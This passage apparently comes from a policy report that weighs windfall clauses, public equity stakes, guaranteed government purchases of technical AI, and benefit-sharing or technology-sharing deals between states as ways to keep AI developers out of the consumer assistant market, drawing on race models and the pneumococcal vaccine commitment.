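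Under the clause, the winner gives away a fraction *τ* of the prize. Firms may care about the causes that receive it, so each donated dollar is worth 1 − *d* to them, where *d* measures how much they mind giving it away. The runner-up now gains less by overtaking, so the leader can afford to be more careful. Its safety level becomes

*s* = Δ(1 − *τd*) / (*e*(1 − *τ*))

again with a maximum of 1. The table applies this formula to the same example, with *d* = 0.3.

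| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 32% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both firms do better with a pledge because it makes the prize smaller but more likely to survive. Without one, a disaster will probably destroy it. But the pledge has to be large to reduce that risk much. Under the brackets proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues, a firm whose profit was 2% of gross world product would give up about 10% of that profit, which in this example reduces the chance of disaster by only three percentage points.

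Bova and colleagues then ask whether firms would sign before they know who is ahead. In their standard case, two firms have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, and *e* is 0.5. Without a clause, the average chance of disaster is 23%. The firms would pledge the entire prize if they considered giving it away at most about 40% as bad as a disaster. With five firms, the formulas give a 45% chance of disaster, and firms would sign even if they considered giving the prize away 67% as bad as a disaster, which means they would sign even if they would rather lose to a rival than win and donate the prize.

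Firms are more willing to sign a windfall clause when the race is dangerous. The more likely winning is to end in disaster, the less a firm expects to gain without the clause, so it has less to lose by signing. Firms are also more likely to sign if they know the race is dangerous, because those that see little risk would expect little benefit from the extra safety and would mostly notice the cost.

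To get everyone to join, Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that binds nobody until every competitor has signed. They also find that firms often have more reason to agree to a clause after learning one another's capabilities than before. They conclude from this that firms that signed early would have no reason to leave, although the leader might want to renegotiate. In the table, for example, the leader would rather pledge 68% than 100%.

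This conclusion seems too optimistic. A firm that is far ahead can be careful even without a clause, so the clause would cost it money and add little safety. With *d* = 0.3, a leader that has pledged everything would rather cancel the clause whenever it would have chosen a safety level above 0.7 without it. In the standard two-firm case, this happens about two-thirds of the time. The clause might still prevent a dangerous race when the firms are close.

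Large pledges also discourage investment. In the comments on *FHI Report*, a forum post announcing the original proposal, a former equity analyst called Larks pointed out that a project with a 20% return would yield only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and the clause's top rate of 50%. Investors would prefer firms that hadn't signed. If every capable developer signed, people worried about the race might welcome slower investment, but otherwise the money could move to a developer that hadn't signed.

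### Paying the firms that stay out

As described so far, the clause affects behaviour only by making the prize smaller, much as pooling would. The standard version pays the public, so a developer that leaves the human-facing market receives nothing for the profit it gives up. The clause could also pay developers that leave.

A windfall clause could instead require signatories to pay their windfall to developers that had stayed out of the human-facing market, in proportion to the years inspectors had certified. A developer that sold assistants would lose all its certified years. If everyone complied, the money would have to come from a technical breakthrough, such as an AI system that designs far better drugs.

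Timing is the biggest problem. Suppose a developer gives up $10 billion a year now in return for a one in ten chance of yearly payments that start after ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, the payments would have to be about $260 billion a year to match what it gave up. Under the original brackets, a signatory would owe enough to compensate this one developer only if it earned more than $2.4 trillion a year, or 2% of today's world output.

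Lower thresholds would make payments more likely, but the generous estimate of technical AI sales was only $3.5 billion a year. They would also make signing more expensive, and the low cost of signing is the main reason a firm might agree to the clause.

A developer can't pay this year's computing bills with money it may receive in ten years. It could sell investors its claim to that money, but it would then have no payment to lose if it returned to the assistant market. The contract could cancel the claim after a breach even if investors owned it, but they would then pay less for it because its value would depend on the developer staying out of the market.

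The developer would also be most tempted to break the agreement at the start, when its claim is worth little and it could earn real money from assistants, while the signatory would be most tempted at the end, when it owes a fortune. A firm that expected a windfall soon would be unlikely to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a firm's willingness to sign is evidence that it isn't about to earn one. Developers that stayed out might therefore hold promises mainly from firms that would never have to pay.

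OpenAI's limit on profits is a discouraging precedent. In 2019 the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit took a stake of about 26% instead.

A firm large enough to owe a windfall would also be hard to beat in court. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might find loopholes, outspend the recipients, or bribe and threaten officials. They suggest giving recipients shares in the firm, making the firm pay their legal fees, and giving them access to any AI that would help the firm in court. Some forms of evasion are fairly easy to block. The contract could count a subsidiary's profits as the firm's own, along with the price of any AI the firm sold to an outsider. It is harder to stop a firm from spending everything it earns on growth and reporting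 no profit. OpenAI's losses suggest that a very valuable company can do this.

Developers that had stayed out would probably do more to enforce the contract than the public would, because each would be owed a specific sum and have its own lawyers. But payments to rivals aren't charity, so the legal argument about donations would not apply to them. In the same forum discussion, another commenter suggested that AI firms could agree to share a windfall as a way to insure one another's shareholders. Someone replied with a warning that this might break antitrust law.

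The firm could hand over shares when it signs, which would leave less to collect later. The shares would need protection against dilution. Larks described a startup that pledges part of the profits on its existing shares, then issues new shares to investors and employees until the original ones make up about 1% of the company.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Several proposals in 2026 would give the American public shares in AI companies without waiting for a windfall. On 6 April, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund in a paper covered by Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would benefit every citizen, including people with no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).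 By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and stopped accepting new ones.

In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to the United States (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI had been discussing donating a 1% to 5% stake with White House officials for more than a year, and taxpayers would not have to put in any money.

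President Trump has been receptive to government stakes in AI companies. Deutscher (2026) reported on the possibility in early June in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. Later that month, Trump was looking for a way to secure a stake and said it would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, in a bill whose text appeared in June, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The companies would pay in stock, which would go into a national fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The tax would apply to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million. The government would get equal representation on their boards and could block decisions that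 harmed the public, according to 杨's *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税*, a Chinese report on the bill. McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026) reports that the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and would pay out 5% a year, or about $1,000 per person.

None of this has yet given the public a stake. Hornstein writes in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that state pension funds may profit from Anthropic's shares long before any of the proposals takes effect. Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it becomes law before then.

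None of these plans was meant to pay for restraint. At November's valuations, a 5% stake in each of OpenAI and Anthropic is worth about $138 billion in total, less than a quarter of the cheapest buyout estimated earlier. The government also couldn't easily raise that much by selling the shares, because their price would fall as soon as investors learned it planned to use the money to shrink the companies.

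Sanders's fund is large enough on paper. A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, slightly more than the highest yearly estimate for the broad boundary. If $7 trillion is half the value of the taxed companies, they are worth $14 trillion in total, about five times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Most of the fund's value would therefore come from larger companies, many of which have other businesses to rely on. But spending the payout this way would mean that Americans lose their $1,000 a year as well as their AI assistants.

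The board seats might be more useful than the money for restraining companies. A government with half the votes and a veto might be able to keep a company out of the assistant market without buying anyone out. It would bear half the loss as a shareholder, and the other shareholders would probably sue over their half.

### The state as shareholder

A government that owns part of an AI company profits from the market it may need to restrain. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that the plan raises questions about this kind of conflict. But the federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so a 5% stake would raise its share of each extra dollar of taxable profit only to about 25%. A 50% stake would raise it to about 60%. The conflict is therefore much more serious under Sanders's plan than under Altman's, although Sanders's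 plan would also give the government more power to act.

Tax revenue is also less visible to voters than a cheque. A voter who receives $1,000 a year from AI companies has an obvious reason to oppose any rule that would shrink the payment, and politicians would know this.

Companies might offer shares for this reason. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Insurance against regulation could be cheap. If a company's owners see a 20% chance that regulation will make it worthless, giving away 5% of the shares pays for itself as long as it reduces that chance to below about 16%.

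State ownership has had mixed effects in other harmful trades. In China, one state organisation both runs and regulates the cigarette monopoly, and smoking remains very common. Sweden's government owns the country's main chain of alcohol shops, but the chain's official purpose is to limit the harm from drinking. It has short opening hours and doesn't try to maximise profit. The effect of state ownership therefore depends heavily on the owner's legal duties. The people running a fund that pays every citizen a dividend would have a strong reason to seek high profits.

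Supporters of a broad stake can reply that a government with an equal share of every developer wouldn't care which one won. That would remove one reason to protect a favourite company or help it race. But it would still care how much the whole industry earned. In the earlier three-firm example, a 5% stake in each firm brings in 3 a year if all three sell assistants and nothing if they all stay out.

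A stake in AI companies gives its owner a financial reason to oppose restraint when most of the harm from a disaster would fall on the public. As with profit pooling, this changes if the companies themselves have enough to lose, because an owner of all of them would then want restraint.

The proposed stakes also cover only American companies. If those companies left the assistant market and Chinese developers took their customers, the American fund would lose money and users would not be much safer. A government with a large stake might therefore be even less willing to accept restraint unless foreign developers accepted it too.

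Giving the public shares that pay out only on a company's technical business could reduce the conflict, because the public would then gain when a developer moved staff and computers from assistants to science. General Motors issued shares of this kind in the 1980s, with dividends tied to the earnings of its subsidiary Hughes. But a developer's technical and assistant businesses would probably run on the same models and data centres, so it could shift profit between them by changing how it divided the costs.

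## Guaranteed public purchases of technical AI

A government could also promise to buy protein designs, new materials or chip layouts from AI developers. If the promised purchases were large enough, a developer could earn from technical AI some of what it now earns from assistants, and taxpayers would get something useful for their money. Governments and charities have used purchase guarantees before, mostly for vaccines and with some success, but those sellers remained free to sell their other products.

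### Five ways to buy

The main arrangements differ in what triggers payment and in who loses money if the work fails.

| Arrangement | What triggers payment | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Delivery of the agreed work, or proof of what it cost | The firm if the price is fixed, the state if it reimburses costs |
| Minimum purchase guarantee | Delivery of an agreed quantity, whether or not the state still needs it | The firm if it can't deliver, the state if demand is weak |
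| Advance market commitment | A user orders a product that meets the standard | The firm, if the product fails or nobody orders it |
| Milestone prize | A firm passes a test set in advance | The firms, including any that lose to a faster rival |
| Capacity payment | Inspectors confirm that a firm is ready to supply | The firm if it isn't ready, the state if it never needs the capacity |

A small firm may be unable to compete for a prize, because prizes pay only on success. Some schemes therefore pay in stages. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, is trying to build up vaccine manufacturing in Africa. Its *Amended AVMA key terms* offer a manufacturer $10 million to $25 million for reaching a milestone, then a top-up on each dose, within an overall cap.

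A buyer that makes a capacity payment has to make sure the capacity works. In 2020 the United States agreed to pay Emergent BioSolutions $628 million, largely to reserve space in its Baltimore vaccine factory. Contamination there the following year ruined ingredients for up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. For AI, the capacity would be computers. A developer that left the assistant market might still owe its suppliers tens of billions of dollars for computing, and a state could take over some of those contracts for scientific use.

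### How an advance market commitment works

Once a company has spent the money to develop a vaccine for poor countries, buyers can push the price down towards the cost of production. A company that foresees this may not invest at all. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model an advance market commitment as a solution, because donors fix the terms before the company invests. Donors pay a premium on the first doses, and the company agrees to keep supplying at lower prices afterwards, as Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011) explain in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*.

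Suppose a firm sells *q* doses at a capped price *p*, and donors add a top-up *s* to each dose until the firm's share of the fund, *F*, runs out. Its total revenue is

revenue = *pq* + min(*sq*, *F*)

Once the fund is spent, the firm earns only *p* for each further dose.

Donors tested this on vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. The capped price and the top-up were both $3.50. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how the donors divided a $1.5 billion fund according to the supply each firm promised. The donors projected a need for 200 million doses a year, so a firm that promised 30 million a year for ten years could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It would earn $7 on roughly its first 64 million doses, which would take a little over two years at full output, and $3.50 on the rest. Over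 ten years it would sell 300 million doses for about $1.3 billion, and less than a fifth of that would come from the top-up.

The donors had good reason to tie the money to promised capacity. If they had offered only a top-up, a single supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund.

The premium would come too early to sustain restraint. An AI developer on these terms would collect it in the first few years and then be most tempted to go back to selling assistants. The state would have to hold back part of the fund for later years or keep refilling it.

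A purchase guarantee would also need a unit to count. Regulators can check a dose of vaccine against a standard, and a laboratory can check whether a protein design works, but general help with research is much harder to count. For products still far from the market, Kremer and colleagues recommend that users pay part of the price, to test whether they want the product. A state could similarly ask laboratories to pay part of the price, so that it doesn't fund thousands of designs nobody uses.

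### What the vaccine commitment achieved

Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged the $1.5 billion in 2007. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year, and they increased their commitments as Gavi asked for more. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had the vaccine and yearly deliveries exceeded 160 million doses, enough for over 50 million children. By 2018 nearly half of children in the eligible countries were getting it, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives.

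It is less clear how much of this the commitment caused. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries already existed in 2007, and vaccines against the strains common in poorer countries were in late trials. Critics such as the sociologist Donald Light objected that donors were rewarding two large companies for work they had already done. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid comparison to show what the firms would have supplied without the commitment, or at what price.

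The best available evidence comes from comparing the pneumococcal vaccine, which had an advance market commitment, with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without one. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, the pneumococcal programme would have reached 67 million fewer infants. The commitment may well have led firms to build capacity sooner, but the two vaccines could differ in other ways, such as how hard they are to make. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews, called for further checks on the estimates. The clearest case of a new supplier is the Serum Institute of India, whose cheaper vaccine qualified in 2019 while $262 million of the fund was still uncommitted. But the institute had also received substantial research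 funding, so its entry can't be attributed to the commitment alone.

The donors may have paid too much. Buyers later got the price down to $2.90 and both original firms kept supplying, which Kremer and colleagues take as a sign that at least one would have accepted less from the start. They still defend the higher price. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower offer carried even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse. Anyone paying firms to stay out of the AI assistant market has a similar reason to be generous, because a single firm that refused could have the whole market to itself.

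The pneumococcal case is weak evidence about products that nobody has invented yet. Frontier, a fund backed by Stripe, Alphabet, Meta and others, pledged $925 million in 2022 to buy carbon removal, most of it reliant on immature technology. By 2025 suppliers had delivered a small fraction of what Frontier had ordered.

### Paying before the results are in

Economists call research funding *push* and payment for results *pull*. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, used both. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development and then a $1.5 billion order for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no American development money and relied on a $1.95 billion order, payable only if regulators authorised its vaccine. Both vaccines were in use by December 2020. The government also promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion, but American regulators never authorised its vaccine.

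Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, compare Warp Speed with the pneumococcal scheme. They consider advance commitments very promising but think other kinds of support are needed too. Small technical AI firms would probably also need push funding, which is paid up front, since they can't wait years to be paid. But push funding is a poor way to buy restraint, because the firm gets the money before it has stayed out of the human-facing market.

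### Selling to the state and to consumers at once

Suppose a developer earns 20 a year from assistants, and the state offers it technical contracts worth another 15 a year in profit. The developer accepts the contracts, keeps selling assistants and earns 35. The contracts don't reduce its incentive to sell assistants, because they don't depend on what else it sells.

The purchases could even help a developer's assistant business. If the same general model designs materials and answers consumers' questions, public money helps pay for its training. A large technical order might displace some assistant sales while computing capacity is scarce, but the developer can usually order more computers.

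This is roughly the situation in the United States. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among at least 24 organisations that have signed agreements with the Department of Energy, which leads the work. In October 2026 technology companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into the mission's consortium, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Companies contribute in the hope of earning revenue later, as Host (2026) explains in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*. The largest sellers of assistants are therefore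 willing to supply technical AI to the government without a guaranteed purchase, and without having to leave any market.

### What exclusivity would cost

To keep suppliers out of the human-facing market, the state would have to make staying out a condition of its contracts. American procurement law already has a similar condition. Since 2020 it has barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei and ZTE equipment, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the contract.

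An exclusive contract has to replace the developer's forgone profit. In the three-firm example, that took 20 a year, or 22.7 if rivals would take a year to respond to a breach. A purchase also has to cover the cost of the work, so if a fifth of the price is profit, the state has to buy 100 worth of technical work a year for the developer to earn 20.

The state keeps the work, so this could still be a better deal than cash. The work costs the developer 80 to produce, and the state pays 100 for it. If the work is worth 90 to the public, the state's net cost is 10, half the cash payment of 20. If it is worth only 50, the net cost is 50 and the state should have paid cash. In general, buying is better than paying cash only if the work is worth more than it costs to produce. The first few hundred drug designs might easily be worth that much. Later ones would probably be worth less, since laboratories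 can test only so many.

To get OpenAI and Anthropic to give up only their consumer products, a state would have to match their current consumer sales by buying $23 billion to $35 billion of technical work a year, assuming that work had the same profit margin as assistants. The lowest estimate for matching their expected growth was $57 billion a year in profit, which would require purchases of $190 billion a year at a 30% margin. American federal agencies distribute about $200 billion a year for all research and development, according to the White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026). The state could buy less work at inflated prices, but the excess would in effect be a cash payment.

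### Affiliates and spin-offs

Alphabet owns both Google and the drug designer Isomorphic Labs. If exclusivity applied only to the company that signed the contract, Isomorphic could sign and Google could keep selling its Gemini assistant. The rule on Huawei equipment had the same gap when it took effect in 2020, because it covered the contractor but not its parent or affiliates.

A condition that covered every company under common control would close that gap but would not prevent a spin-off. A developer could give its assistant business to its own shareholders as a separate company. The same people would then own both companies, and the state would be paying one to abstain while the other sold assistants. Similarly, Huawei sold its Honor phone brand in 2020 after American export controls had cut off its supplies, and Honor went on making phones under its new owners.

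To prevent this, the contract would have to stop the developer from selling or licensing its models, user data or brand to anyone who would use them for assistants. It would also need to cover models the developer rents to other businesses. Even then, the assistant team could resign and start again with new investors. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

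### Who would accept the condition

Specialist firms would give up very little by signing an exclusive contract. IFP mentions Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Radical AI, start-ups that have raised large sums to build automated laboratories. A contract worth $50 million a year in profit would attract any developer that expected to make less than that from assistants, but OpenAI would turn it down. Most of the money would therefore go to firms that would have stayed out of the human-facing market anyway.

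Guaranteed purchases might still do some good. A specialist developer that is running out of money may be tempted to turn its model into a chatbot, and a reliable customer would make that less likely. A general developer whose assistant was failing might also use a contract to leave the assistant market. A larger technical AI industry would also give researchers other places to work, which could make it slightly harder for assistant companies to hire.

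But specialist firms often build their products on general models rented from the large developers, so some of the public money would go to the companies the state wants to draw out of the human-facing market. The state could require suppliers to use technical-only models throughout, if good enough ones exist. There may be demand for such models, because IFP expects many of the Genesis Mission's goals to need specially built models as well as off-the-shelf language models.

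### Public budgets for AI in science

Current budgets are much too small for exclusive contracts with the leading developers. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 agencies, but these include research awards, datasets and facilities, so developers could expect only part of the money.

Universities and national laboratories have led most of the projects so far. Companies lead only 19 of the Department of Energy's first 278, according to Smith (2026), in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*. Smith also reports that the Department of War expects to commit more than $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 more awards,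 worth $159 million in total, for work such as simulating a fusion device and designing enzymes.

In October 2025 the European Commission set out to double the AI spending in its main research programme to more than €3 billion a year. That money covers far more than AI for science. China put science first in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 but published no overall budget for it. A Chinese state fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion, invests in the AI industry generally. The American, European and Chinese sums total about $17 billion. Even if a payer could spend all of that on technical AI every year, it would still be less than the $23 billion of purchases needed in the cheapest case.

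Governments also buy AI for their own staff. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) finds significant growth in US federal AI contracts. But some of this money goes to the human-facing market. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's use of their assistants for $1, presumably to win paying customers later. A government that wanted developers to leave the human-facing market would first have to stop buying from it.

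Few recent plans involve purchase commitments. In November 2025 the British government promised to spend up to £100 million as the first customer for AI chips from British start-ups. The White House science office has recommended prizes and other alternatives to ordinary grants, and agencies have guidance to follow its report in their 2028 budgets, according to AERA's *OSTP Releases “Science: A New Golden Age” Report*. Public money for AI safety, such as Canadian and German support for LawZero, has mostly paid for research in advance. None of these plans would pay an established developer to give up its assistants.

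### Whether the state would keep buying

A developer that closed its assistant business would need to believe that the state would keep buying for many years. The Genesis Mission's funding is not very reassuring. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money would come from existing agencies while total federal science funding was set to fall in 2027. More than $250 million for the first research awards came from the Department of Energy's own budget, according to the American Institute of Physics. The administration also requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, but a House spending bill left the office unfunded (House Science Committee, *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). The mission's head, Darío Gil, disputes reports that it is diverting money from other research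 (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Congress can set money aside for longer. In 2004 it reserved $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which buys medicines and vaccines against biological and other weapons. An early contract promised VaxGen, a small company, $877.5 million on delivery of anthrax vaccine. The government cancelled the contract in 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline, and the company never recovered. Congress later moved part of the reserve to other uses. The pneumococcal donors offered stronger protection, because the World Bank agreed to pass money to Gavi on schedule even if a donor paid late.

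Universities and laboratories that received public contracts would lobby to keep them, which might make the purchases last. But they would have little reason to defend the exclusivity condition, and the largest developers would press the government to drop it. Kremer and colleagues expect firms to lobby over product specifications too, so that only their own approach qualifies. Companies that sell AI assistants would presumably want a definition of technical AI that included their general-purpose models.

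### Dependence on a single buyer

The American government is a small customer for most large technology companies, so they can resist its terms. In 2026 Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to an AI contract clause proposed by the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. They disliked its "unbiased AI principles" and the possibility that it would exclude open-source AI (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

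A developer that had given up its assistants for one buyer would find it much harder to object. This is the hold-up problem that advance market commitments were supposed to solve. A contract could fix prices for a decade, but the government might still change the work it wanted or refuse to renew.

Some of that work could be dangerous. The Genesis Mission's goals include faster design of conventional and nuclear weapon components, and an AI with no knowledge of people could still help with that. A developer that relied on the government for nearly all its income would find it hard to refuse weapons work. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that bans vendor kill switches in defence AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump signs NSPM-11 to rush AI into military, block China*. A vendor under that rule couldn't shut its system down if it found a serious fault or misuse. Several governments could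 buy jointly so that no single one controlled the developer's income, but they would have to agree on what to buy and how to divide the cost.

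## Payments and shared access between states

If the United States persuaded every American developer to leave the assistant market, developers in China or the Gulf could take their customers. Washington can't easily buy out those foreign developers because their governments may want them to grow, so it would have to deal with the governments instead. States also care about security, independence and influence, so an offer to a state can include things a company would have little use for.

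### What one state can offer another

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a state can share the benefits of AI. It can share the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, data and skilled staff. It can share access to finished systems through apps, software interfaces (APIs) or freely downloadable models. Or it can share the proceeds, for example by passing on part of its AI companies' profits or the tax it collects from them. Many supporters of benefit sharing want poorer countries to grow faster or to have more control over the technology they use. Dennis and colleagues also discuss the more strategic motive of making access conditional on following safety rules. A side payment for restraint would work the same way.

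According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of the same report, access is relatively easy to share, while money is hard to arrange but gives recipients the most freedom. Spreading computing power more widely could also slow progress at the frontier, which someone paying for restraint might accept.

A state can also offer other states protection against attack and a say in how it develops AI. These offers differ in how easily it can withdraw them and how much they would help a recipient that broke the agreement.

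| Offer | Can the giver take it back? | Would it help a recipient that broke the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Only future instalments | Yes, by paying for a new programme |
| AI chips | Not easily after delivery | Yes, directly |
| Use of a model on the giver's computers | At any time | A little, if the giver monitors use |
| A copy of the model itself | No | Yes, directly |
| Shares in AI companies | Only by confiscating them | About as much as money |
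| A promise of military protection | Yes, at a cost to the giver's reputation | Not directly |
| A vote or veto over AI development | Depends on who enforces it | Not directly |

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the US government could use AI's benefits in diplomacy, distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing, such as monitored use of a model, leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged. Power sharing, such as providing a copy of the model or a veto over what the giver builds next, makes the recipient significantly stronger. The line is blurry because a large enough gift of money also confers power.

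The essay suggests that benefits may not be enough to persuade China to give up its most advanced AI development. The United States could later break its promise, keep the technology and leave China with almost nothing. Leaving the assistant market would be a smaller sacrifice, because China could continue with scientific AI and presumably with military AI. But a government may also value assistants for their influence over what people read and believe, and so might still ask for power in return.

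### Membership as a payment

A group of states can also make membership valuable. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies form a group whose members commit to regulating the most capable AI systems at home, sharing the benefits of those systems, and keeping dangerous systems away from non-members, partly through export controls on chips. The shared benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation. They could include subsidised use of models, help in adapting models to local needs, computing power or cash, and recipients would have a large say in which they receive. The group could expel a state that broke the rules and cut it off from advanced AI hardware and software.

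Export controls would make membership more attractive and, unlike cash paid to members, also raise an outsider's cost of entering the market.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues combine similar elements in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (December 2025). Their three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. They want to pair access with safety, but their main concern is that billions of people could miss out on AI's benefits. Their framework is therefore better suited to recruiting countries with little AI industry than to buying out a country that already has one.

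The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies mainly on permitting members to own and use large groups of AI chips under inspection. The treaty's technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. If that proved too weak, members could stop outsiders from renting chips or using models remotely. The draft mentions security and access to AI infrastructure as further rewards, and economic sanctions if rewards don't persuade a state to join. The United States and China would run the treaty at first, each with a veto.

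The treaty's leaders give up very little by granting permission, but MIRI's conditions would have to change before permission could persuade states to hold back from the assistant market. The draft limits the training of more capable models but lets companies keep running existing ones, including ChatGPT, so a member could sell assistants around the world and still receive every benefit of the treaty. The draft also explicitly permits research on drugs, materials and other specific applications, so a stricter version could leave technical-only AI largely alone.

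### Why technology can work where cash fails

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a race between a leader and a laggard towards a decisive AI breakthrough. It shows why the laggard may refuse if the leader offers it money to stop, and why an offer of technology might succeed. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

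In each period of the model, each country decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both countries. If only one country has a discovery, it gets the full value, but once both have it, each gets half. Any discovery could be the breakthrough that ends the race. After that, the winner gains something in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

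Under a technology-sharing deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, both return to racing permanently. The leader is guaranteed to win and has fewer accidents. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research.

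If the leader pays the laggard cash to stop racing, the gap between them grows, because the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard stands still. Suppose the laggard would give up racing once it was five discoveries behind. The leader could then stop paying without any risk. A laggard that was four behind would anticipate this and resume racing while it still had a chance, so the leader would have no reason to pay it at that point either. The same reasoning applies at three behind and at every smaller gap, so the laggard never accepts the deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the laggard remains a threat, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word.

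Stafford and Trager find that cash and technology deals both work in some cases, and that only cash works in others. Cash fails when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. If discoveries are rare, even a laggard close to the cut-off can expect many more payments. AI has been advancing quickly, which favours technology over cash, although nobody knows how far away a decisive breakthrough is.

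The size of the gap also matters. In one example, the loss per period from losing the race is four times the gain from winning it.

| Laggard is behind by | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Accepts the deal | Refuses |
| 2 discoveries | Accepts | Accepts |
| 3 or more | Refuses | Accepts |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three behind, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, since a deal requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. Higher stakes can help the two sides reach a deal. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing until it equals the benefit of winning, the leader refuses to share at every gap because it has less to fear from a race.

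The effect appears only when ordinary discoveries have a middling value. If they are worth little, a distant laggard always drops out or accepts a deal. If they are worth a lot, no deal is possible, however large or small the gap. The assistant market makes this last case a concern because it makes ordinary advances very profitable long before any breakthrough. A restraint agreement would have to remove that profit and offer scientific AI that is valuable enough without it.

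Two of the model's assumptions fit such an agreement poorly. The model assumes that the leader keeps racing while only the laggard stops, whereas a restraint agreement would ask both to leave the market. If both stood still, the gap would not grow and a cash deal would be less likely to unravel. But general research might continue, making the leader increasingly able to return to the market. The model also assumes that a laggard gets the leader's discoveries only if the leader chooses to share them. In Gan's study of a pause between two countries, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader anyway. That figure comes from fitting a model to an illustrative scenario, but if it is even roughly right, the leader would be offering knowledge that the laggard mostly gets without a deal.

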